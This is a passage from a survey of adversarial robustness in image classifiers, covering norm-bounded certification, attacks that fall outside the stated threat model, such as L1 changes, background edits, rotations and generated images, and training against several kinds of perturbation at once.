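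The case for certification is stronger because a certificate holds against every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues favour a method based on Lipschitz constants. If the winning label leads by a margin $\Delta$ and the lead can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then no change smaller than $\Delta/K$ can alter the prediction. A lead of 2 and a $K$ of 4 would guarantee a radius of 0.5. The calculation is quick enough to run on every input, and the system can decline to answer when the radius is too small.

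They also dispute that robustness has to reduce accuracy. If differently labelled inputs are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, some function is both perfectly accurate and robust, and this simple check can certify it. They acknowledge that training may not find that function. The accuracy losses measured on real models are therefore evidence about current training methods and don't prove that the trade-off is permanent.

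### Later answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate doesn't show whether a label is right. It gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. Suppose a filter labels everything below 0 safe and everything above 0 unsafe, and an attacker moves a prohibited item from +1 to −1 without changing its content. The filter now wrongly labels the item safe, but it can still give that label a valid certificate for a budget of 0.5, because every input between −1.5 and −0.5 gets the same label.

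Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate "is not an adversarial example", but their proof assumes that the attacker stayed within the budget. The attacker in the example moved four times that far, so the proof doesn't apply there. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether anything keeps the attacker within the budget.

Certificates also guarantee much less when the attacker uses a different norm. In an image with $d$ numbers, an L2 certificate of radius $r$ covers L-infinity changes only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 therefore covers L-infinity changes only up to about 2.3/255, less than a third of the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for errors, so they recommend showing them only to people with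 trusted access to the model.

They concede that any certified improvement still makes a model more secure, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, a result they call "security theater". This prediction about how people will behave counts against treating a minimum requirement as a complete one, not against norm robustness itself.

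## How norm-robust models fail under other changes

Researchers who defend norm robustness as a minimum requirement agree that it isn't enough for security. The simplest illustration is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which is the first example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly norm robust under every norm and for every budget, because no change to any input can alter its prediction.

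Robust accuracy only partly exposes the problem. It counts an image only if the label is correct, and CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in its ten categories, so a constant classifier has 10% accuracy, both clean and robust. That is low, but still higher than the 0.0% robust accuracy of an ordinary network. A certificate guarantees only that the predicted label can't change, so the constant classifier would receive one for every image, including the 90% it gets wrong.

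Real training can produce such a classifier. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues with different L-infinity budgets. At the usual budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 98.16% on clean images and 91.14% under attack. At 0.4, both figures were 11.35%, and they stayed there for every larger budget except 0.7, where both were 10.28%. The 10,000 MNIST test images include 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so these networks had almost certainly learned to label every image a 1 or, at 0.7, a 7.

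At budgets of 0.5 and above, every ball contains the same mid-grey picture, so no classifier can exceed 11.35% robust accuracy, which a network reaches if it labels every image a 1, the most common digit. At 0.4, the balls around clearly written digits mostly don't overlap, so the collapse there looks like a failure of training.

### Missing a change that matters

A useful network can have a milder form of the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for small changes that make a human see a different digit but leave the model's prediction unchanged. For each test digit, they searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. One version of the attack copied only the patches of pixels that seemed to matter, about 26 pixels on average. Another moved every pixel towards the match by up to 0.3, which keeps the result inside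 the usual L-infinity ball.

Forty people judged the altered images. The patch attack changed the digit that people read in 55% of cases, and the L-infinity attack did so in 21%. The researchers then gave the successful images to six networks, one ordinary and five with some defence. On the L-infinity images, every network kept the old label, except that one network classified one image correctly. Norm robustness requires this mistake, because the prediction must stay the same on these images.

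But the ordinary network did no better on them, so this test doesn't show that norm-robust training makes the fault worse. The patch attack gives some evidence that it does. The ordinary network's labels matched people's on 54% of the altered digits, compared with 38% for a network built to resist L0 changes and 27% for one trained against L2 changes. However, the L-infinity-trained network scored 56%, and the test had only about 55 images, so the gap between 54% and 38% is about nine images.

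Choosing a better budget doesn't necessarily help. Jacobsen and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One has a nearly invisible change with an L2 length of 24.3. The other has the tennis ball removed, a change with an L2 length of only 23.2. An L2 ball large enough to include the harmless change also includes the removal, which arguably calls for a new label.

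### What adversarial training leaves open

A model that is correct throughout every ball can still fail outside it. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in the ball around each of the $n$ training images $x_i$, so the only inputs that affect it are those in the union of the balls,

$$U = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B_\varepsilon(x_i) .$$

Two networks that give the same outputs everywhere in $U$ have the same training loss, even if one handles rotated digits perfectly and the other gets them all wrong. A network's behaviour outside $U$ depends on its design, the starting values of its coefficients and how training proceeds. Robustness may extend to other changes, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

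Robustness in one norm may give little protection against other changes, as a simple MNIST classifier shows. The classifier turns every pixel with a value below 0.5 black and every other pixel white, then runs a neural network on the result. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so changing a pixel by up to 0.3 almost never moves it across the threshold. The first step erases such changes, which makes the classifier highly robust in L-infinity. But if an attacker turns a few black pixels fully white, the first step leaves the change intact and the network has no protection against it. Jacobsen and colleagues add that this classifier can also treat a 1 and a 4 as the same image if the strokes that distinguish them are too faint to cross the threshold.

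### Fewer pixels, larger changes

Sharma and Chen tested this kind of change on the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The Madry group had invited other researchers to attack the network within that limit, but Sharma and Chen dropped the limit. They searched for changes that fooled three undefended networks of the same architecture, and used the defended network only to test the results.

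To find a change $\delta$, their method minimises

$$c \cdot f(x + \delta) + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f$ falls as the lead of a wrong label over the right one grows, until the lead reaches a chosen margin $\kappa$. A larger margin makes it more likely that the altered image will also fool a network that the attacker hasn't seen, but it takes a larger change. The L1 term favours changes concentrated on a few pixels. The table gives the results on 1,000 test images when any wrong label counted as a success. The last row is for projected gradient descent with an L-infinity limit of 0.8, the smallest limit at which that attack had its best success rate.

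| Attack | Success against the defended network | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2, $\kappa = 10$ | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| L1 and L2, $\kappa = 30$ | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| L1 and L2, $\kappa = 50$ | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| L1 and L2, $\kappa = 70$ | 99.8% | 90.8 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Projected gradient descent, limit 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

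The grey haze described earlier, which stays inside the ball, has an L1 distance of 235.2 and an L2 distance of 8.4. All four versions of the mixed attack make a smaller change than the haze by both measures. They are outside the ball only because they change a few pixels by a lot. The network almost always fails under these attacks, even though it resists the haze.

The claim that these changes are hard to see is the weaker part of the result. Sharma and Chen base it on the lower L1 and L2 distances and on sample pictures, but the pictures come from the version with $\kappa = 10$, which succeeded only 39.9% of the time. The versions with success rates above 99% alter the image considerably more, though that wouldn't matter to an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

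### Backgrounds and lines

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same network without trying to hide their changes to the images. They used MNIST classification as a stand-in for filtering prohibited photographs, so they required every altered image to still show the original digit clearly.

In their main attack, they changed only the background behind the digit. They counted as foreground every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one, and let the attacker set the remaining pixels to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. The altered images were so far from the originals in every Lp norm that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. Enlarging the ball therefore would not fix the problem, for much the same reason that training collapsed at large budgets.

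The rule for finding the background works only for MNIST, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a motivated attacker could outline the background of a photograph by hand. The result didn't surprise them, because the network's designers had trained it only against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

Their other attack takes even less skill. The attacker draws a line across the digit at a random angle and, if the network still gives the right label, tries another. This doesn't require the network's coefficients, architecture or training data. The median number of tries before an error was 6. If every digit were equally easy to attack, that would mean a success rate of about 11% per try. A white line on a black background changes pixels by nearly their full range, so no such image lies in the balls used for training.

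By comparison, the test set attack needs a median of 43 tries against a network with 98.4% accuracy. The line attack is about seven times faster and lets the attacker keep the same digit throughout. A few of the errors may be arguable, since a line in the wrong place could make a 1 look like a 7.

### Rotations and shifts

Gilmer and colleagues report results only for the defended network, so the background and line attacks show that norm-robust training was not enough, but not whether it helped. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran the same test on ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet).

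Each attack is defined by only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so the researchers could try a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, 775 combinations in all. An image counted as correct only if the network labelled all 775 versions correctly. The researchers also measured accuracy after one random rotation and shift, and after the worst of ten random ones. They tested an L-infinity-trained network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

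| Images | Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

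On MNIST, the norm-robust network did much worse than the ordinary one, and nearly all of the difference came from shifts. When the attacker could only rotate, the two networks scored 72.03% and 70.98%, but with only shifts allowed, the norm-robust network got 34.13% and the ordinary one 89.80%. On CIFAR-10, the norm-robust network did slightly better on the full grid, 6.02% against 2.80%, despite its lower clean accuracy, but both figures are too low to be useful to a defender.

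Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent. When they combined the two kinds of attack, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone. Their results fit this conclusion better than the claim that norm-robust training generally helps with other changes, or that it generally hurts.

An MNIST network trained on randomly rotated and shifted digits kept 95.79% accuracy on the grid, so rotated digits aren't inherently hard to read. The attack also worked without pushing any of the picture out of the frame. The researchers added a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new ordinary networks on the bordered pictures, but accuracy under attack still fell to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

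The experiment also showed that gradient search, the usual way to measure robustness inside a norm ball, can greatly overestimate robustness to rotations and shifts. A 200-step search for the worst angle and shift using projected gradient descent left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy, while the grid search cut it to 2.80%. Ten random tries also lowered accuracy far more than the gradient search did. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a search that always climbs gets stuck on one of them.

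An attacker needed only ten random rotations and shifts, chosen without looking at the network's answers, to find an error for about four in five CIFAR-10 images, whether or not the network had norm-robust training.

### Images made from scratch

An attacker who only has to produce a believable image doesn't need a starting image. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of someone who replaces a stop sign with a newly made one. The new sign's font and size may differ from the original's, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign.

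They used a generator $g$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a label $y$ into a new image of that class. For the label 3, each choice of $z$ gives a different handwritten 3. The attack searches for a $z$ that satisfies

$$f\big(g(z, y)\big) \neq y ,$$

where $f$ is the classifier under attack. The search also keeps $z$ close to a random starting point, so that it doesn't find the same image every time, and favours images that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class.

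No original image exists to supply the right label, so people had to check the results. Five online workers labeled each image, with the option to say it didn't belong to any class. Their majority vote matched the true label on 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. The attack counted as successful if the majority chose the intended class and the classifier chose a different one.

The table compares these success rates with those of attacks inside a norm ball. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task was to tell men from women. For the certified networks, the middle column gives the highest success rate that the certificates allow for changes of up to 0.1.

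| Defended network | Success inside the norm ball | Success with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified by the method of Raghunathan and others | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, certified by the method of Kolter and Wong | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, the network of Madry and colleagues | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

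The two columns measure different things, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The middle column is the share of given images for which an attack in the norm ball finds an error. The last column is the share of the generator attack's finished images that people recognise, and the attacker can produce as many of these as needed. The figure of 85.2% therefore means that an attacker who wants a recognisable digit that the network of Madry and colleagues will misread can make one with few failed attempts, not that the network gets 85.2% of all realistic digits wrong. The generator attack was less reliable for the digit 1, where its success rates against the two certified networks were 48.3% and 57.3%.

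An attacker could also have reached similar success rates by using a larger norm ball. Against the two certified networks, ordinary gradient attacks with budgets of 0.31 and 0.2 succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time, but their images were easier to spot as artificial. When the researchers showed people a real digit next to an attack image and asked which was artificial, people picked out the gradient attack's images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so people could often tell the generated digits from real ones too. Outside such a side-by-side test, an attacker who only needs to avoid suspicion may not need digits that are indistinguishable from real ones.

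Song and colleagues then tested other networks on the images that had fooled Madry and colleagues' network. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, so the images were not especially hard to read and the errors were mostly specific to the targeted network. By Goodfellow's criteria, this makes the images less dangerous, because an attacker without access to the target would have trouble finding them. Adding a little noise, up to 0.3 per pixel, made the images more likely to fool other networks. The better certified network's accuracy fell from 98.2% on ordinary digits to 63.0% on the noisy images.

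### Certificates for wrong labels

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images so that a certified classifier gave a wrong label along with a certificate for it. The attack exploits the fact that a certificate doesn't show whether a label is right, which Cullen and colleagues pointed out years later. The change has to be larger than the norm ball allows, and the difficulty is making it look natural.

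Their method replaces the hard limit on size with penalties. It looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises

$$L_\theta(x + \delta) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, \mathrm{Dissim}(\delta) .$$

Here $L$ is high when the classifier gives a wrong label with a strong certificate. $C$ measures the average change in each colour. $TV$ measures how much the change varies from one pixel to the next, so penalising it makes the change smooth. $\mathrm{Dissim}$ measures how differently the red, green and blue values change, so penalising it makes the attack lighten and darken parts of the picture without altering their colour. The resulting change looks like soft shadows, and its Lp norm can be very large.

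They first attacked randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a vote. The certified radius is larger when the copies agree more strongly, and more noise allows larger certificates. The attack therefore optimises the average result over 400 noisy copies, so that most of them get the same wrong label. On the test images for which the classifier gave an answer, the attack always succeeded, and a version restricted to grey shadows succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified L2 radius of ordinary images with that of the attack images.

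| Images | Noise level | Mean radius, ordinary images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the labels of ordinary images at every noise level. A user who accepted only large certificates would therefore make things worse. At the lowest noise level, a minimum radius of 0.2 would probably reject most ordinary images and accept nearly all the attack images. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack produces larger radii on average across the models they tested, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. At higher levels, a large certificate was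 still some evidence that an image was unaltered. The researchers tried only about ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies CIFAR-10 images against L-infinity changes by calculating limits layer by layer. At a budget of 8/255, the larger networks correctly labelled and certified an average of 28.8% of ordinary images, while the attack made them mislabel and certify 32.7% of attacked images. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2% according to the paper's table, though its text gives about 15% for the attack. A user who acted only on certified answers would have accepted a larger share of the attacker's images than of ordinary ones.

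These certificates were all correct, since no small change to any of the attack images would have altered its label. It is less certain that the images look natural, because Ghiasi and colleagues support this claim with the penalties and sample pictures, whereas Song and colleagues asked people.

### Attacks outside the stated threat model

A researcher whose defence has failed in one of these ways can object that it was never meant to stop such an attack. Carlini and colleagues make this a rule in their guide to testing defences. Suppose a researcher claims that a defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, and somebody finds errors with L-infinity changes of less than 0.1. They write that this result "is not a break of the defense". On an MNIST image, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has an L2 length of 2.8, so such errors may lie well outside the claim.

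They have good reasons for the rule. An attacker with no limits could change the network's weights or tamper with its training, and no classifier can withstand that. A defence's designers therefore have to state what it is meant to withstand, and other researchers can refute the claim only by testing it on those terms. Carlini and colleagues say that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If any error counted as a break, every defence would be broken as soon as it was published, and nobody could tell a good one from a bad one.

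The same passage calls attacks outside the threat model important and useful research because they show that a defence may have limited use in practice. It names the work of Sharma and Chen and of Song and colleagues as examples. The attackers largely agree. Song and colleagues say their successful attacks don't mean the certified defences are broken, and Ghiasi and colleagues say theirs don't invalidate the certificates.

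The rule protects only the claim actually made for a defence. None of the attacks described here refuted the claim that a network resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST. But a person posting a prohibited picture can change its background, so the claim that such a network makes a content filter secure is false. Many of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed tested the first kind of claim and used the second as motivation. An attack outside the norm ball is a fair objection to that motivation, although it does not refute the tested claim.

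Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped that a solution to the toy problem of small changes would generalise to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conclude that the best solutions "seem not to generalize to other threat models", citing Sharma and Chen. The experiments give firmer support to the weaker claim that norm robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes, because one successful attack is enough to prove it. To show that norm robustness doesn't even help, a researcher has to run the same attack on a comparable undefended network. Engstrom and colleagues did so and found a large loss on MNIST and a small gain on CIFAR-10.

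The networks in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and most of the tests used MNIST. More recent gains in robust accuracy came from larger networks and extra training data, which might also help with rotations or unusual backgrounds, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how often current models fail. But the objective in adversarial training on a norm ball still covers only perturbations inside the ball, and in 2023 tests by Stimberg and colleagues, this training didn't help against heavily disguised pictures.

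## Training against more kinds of change

If adversarial training protects a model mainly against the changes it trains on, an obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of change. The inner maximum can run over any set an attack algorithm can search, such as rotations, stickers or several norm balls at once. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested how much protection this gives.

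### Worst case and average

Suppose the defender lists $n$ sets of permitted changes, $S_1, \dots, S_n$. Let $e_i(x)$ be 1 if some change in $S_i$ makes the model mislabel the image $x$, and 0 otherwise. There are two natural ways to score the model:

$$R_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_i \, e_i(x) \Big], \qquad R_{\mathrm{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(x) \Big] .$$

$R_{\max}$ is the error rate against an attacker who can pick the most damaging kind of change for each image, and $1 - R_{\max}$ is the union accuracy. $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the error rate averaged over the kinds of change, so it is never higher than $R_{\max}$. $R_{\max}$ matters more for security because an attacker needs only one change that works.

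Each score has a matching training method. For every image in a batch, the engineers run $n$ attacks, one for each set, and get $n$ altered versions. In the worst-case method, they keep only the version with the highest loss and adjust the network's coefficients to get that one right. In the average method, they keep all $n$ versions and adjust the coefficients to lower the mean loss. If $\delta_i$ is the change that attack $i$ finds, the two objectives are

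$$\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E} \Big[ \max_i L_\theta(x + \delta_i, y) \Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \, \mathbb{E} \Big[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\theta(x + \delta_i, y) \Big] .$$

Both methods need $n$ attacks per image, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of sets. Combining ready-made specialists instead is risky. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

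They trained networks by both methods and compared them with networks trained on a single norm. The budgets were 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2 for MNIST, and 4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.8 in L1 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, with union accuracy in the last column.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
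| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST | L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | All three, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| MNIST | All three, worst case | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
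| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | – | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, worst case | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

Training on several norms clearly helps. On MNIST, worst-case training raised union accuracy to 52.4%, compared with 6.8% for the best single-norm network. But a network that matched each single-norm network on its own norm could have reached 71.8%, almost 20 points more. On CIFAR-10 the gap is only about 5 points (61.1% against 66.2%), and much of the protection comes from L1 training, which gives 53.1% alone.

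The method also works for changes that don't form a norm ball in pixel space. Worst-case training against L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts reached a union accuracy of 83.8% on MNIST and 65.7% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained only on L-infinity noise scored 0.2% and 8.7%.

Part of the MNIST shortfall comes from a fault in the training. The L-infinity network's first layer learned filters that respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7, which block small changes much like the thresholding classifier described earlier. An L1 or L2 attack can brighten a few black pixels enough to activate the filters, but a gradient search can't identify which ones to brighten because the filter's gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold. This network therefore scored 66.9% against a gradient-based L1 attack but only 15.0% against an attack that uses only the network's predictions.

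The networks trained on all three norms learned similar thresholds. Their training loss fell partly because the attack failed to find changes that still fooled them. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, which would take a lot of computation.

### When one kind of robustness costs another

Better training may not be enough, because the conflict can come from the data. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial distribution. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$.

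For example, let $p_0$ be 0.95, $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount. This moves their average sum from 300 to −300 and defeats the second classifier, but it can't turn $x_0$ from 1 into −1, so the first classifier still works. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ and defeat the first classifier. Using the same budget on the weak features would move their sum by only 2, which is too little to defeat the second.

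No cleverer classifier can withstand both. After the L-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the L1 attack, an input with label −1 has exactly the same distribution. A classifier that calls such inputs +1 is right about the first group and wrong about the second, and the reverse holds if it calls them −1. The same reasoning applies with the labels swapped, so the two accuracies satisfy

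$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\infty} + \mathrm{Acc}_{1} \leq 1 .$$

Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier does better than one that always answers +1. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for L-infinity noise combined with rotations and shifts. Rotations and shifts can move the strong feature so that it is hidden among the weak ones.

They acknowledge that the distribution is much simpler than real data. In their own tests on photographs, the conflict was far milder, and the combined CIFAR-10 network lost about 4 or 5 points on each norm compared with the specialist. The proof shows that defenders can't count on better training to remove the conflict, but it doesn't measure the size of the conflict for any real task.

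*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured the conflict for 21 attacks on CIFAR-10. The gains and losses in robustness from training on each attack added up to a slightly negative total. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter an image's overall appearance, while training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce Lp robustness. This supports Mangal and colleagues' view of Lp robustness as a foundation. But the researchers started from a network already robust in L-infinity, so it had more Lp robustness to lose than an ordinary network would.

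### Later methods

Some later methods reduce the computation needed for training. For instance, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a procedure that picks one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only the attack for that norm, so the number of attacks per image doesn't grow as norms are added.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) tries to reduce the trade-off by combining several expert networks, with a routing step that decides how to use them for each image. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it reached a union accuracy of 18.23% over L1, L2 and L-infinity, compared with 15.21% for MSD, a method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). On 100 of ImageNet's categories, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD. Its accuracy on unaltered images from those ImageNet categories was 73.58%.

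These are gains of about 3 and 4 points over a method from seven years earlier. An attacker who can choose among just three norm balls still defeats the better model on about four in five CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained for a single norm also score lower under this test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from RobustBench lost an average of 23.5 points when the attacker could use the worst of several norms instead of only L-infinity.

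Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the budgets and the strength of the attacks vary. *S2O* (2026) claims the best results on CIFAR-10, but only for two sets of budgets, one of which allows an L-infinity change four times as large as the other. The researchers behind MSD did not restart their attacks from several random points when they compared it with Tramèr and Boneh's networks, and believed that this matched the original tests. But Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, so the comparison may favor MSD.

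### Why a larger budget doesn't help

A defender could keep a single norm and raise $\varepsilon$ until the ball includes every change an attacker might make. The trouble is that a large ball also contains images whose correct label has changed. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $\varepsilon^{*}(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class:

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x) = \min \{ \|\delta\| : \text{people give } x + \delta \text{ a clear label other than } y \} .$$

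If some harmless change is larger than $\varepsilon^{*}(x)$, no budget is right for that image, as with the photograph of the tennis ball and the strawberry. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input whose true class has changed while the model's answer has stayed the same. Jacobsen and colleagues had demonstrated this fault on MNIST.

The same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They tested an MNIST network that Zhang and others had trained and certified at a budget of 0.4. For 87% of test images, a proof guarantees that the network gives the original label for every perturbation within that budget.

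The researchers used their earlier algorithm to make 100 altered digits within this budget. One researcher also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit of 0.4. The team then asked people which digit each image showed. At least 70% of the judges agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The network gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images, which is very good by the usual scoring, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but here it guarantees mistakes because it rules out a change of answer even when the digit has changed.

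Tests on other networks gave stronger evidence than the 2019 test that norm-robust training makes this fault worse. On the automatically generated images that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for an L-infinity-trained network and 8% for Binary-ABS, another defence. The sample is small, but the ordinary network agreed with people more often than every defended network did on all three sets of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

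Standard test sets don't reveal the problem because they lack the images that would expose it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST this count predicts 8s fairly well, although it has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, since anybody can write a thin 8 or a thick 1. Changes of up to 0.4 barely affect the count, so a network can rely on it and still score well on both clean and robust accuracy. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

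The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to such large changes. They expect photograph classifiers to run into the same trade-off as the allowed changes get larger.

### Blur, noise and weather

Norm-based training can help with some changes well outside the ball. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) tested networks on 15 kinds of accidental damage, including noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity.

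An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.6% of the damaged images correctly. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7% but lowered accuracy on undamaged images by about 2 points. Training with an L2 budget of 0.1 did slightly better, at 83.4%, so robustness to very small changes carried over to damage that typically had an L2 length about ten times as large.

It did so only because the budget was small. At 8/255, the usual choice for security research, accuracy on damaged images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with no defence. Kireev and colleagues think earlier studies found no benefit because they tested published robust networks without adjusting the budget. The network with the highest robust accuracy is therefore not the best one to use against blur and noise.

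The benefit was also uneven. The adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one on images with fog or reduced contrast. On 100 ImageNet categories, adversarial training with the better norm raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, did better on both datasets, with 86.6% on CIFAR-10 and 52.3% on the ImageNet categories.

The main limitation for security is that accidental damage, such as fog in a camera image, isn't chosen to fool the network. An attacker can try many changes and submit the worst. Kireev and colleagues note that protection against worst-case changes doesn't extend far beyond the perturbation budget used in training, unlike the protection they measured against accidental damage.

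### Glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested changes that an attacker chooses. In one attack, the attacker fills a pair of eyeglass frames with an optimised pattern to fool a face recogniser. The frames cover 6.5% of the picture, and the attacker can change the pixels inside them by any amount. In another attack, the attacker puts optimised stickers on a stop sign.

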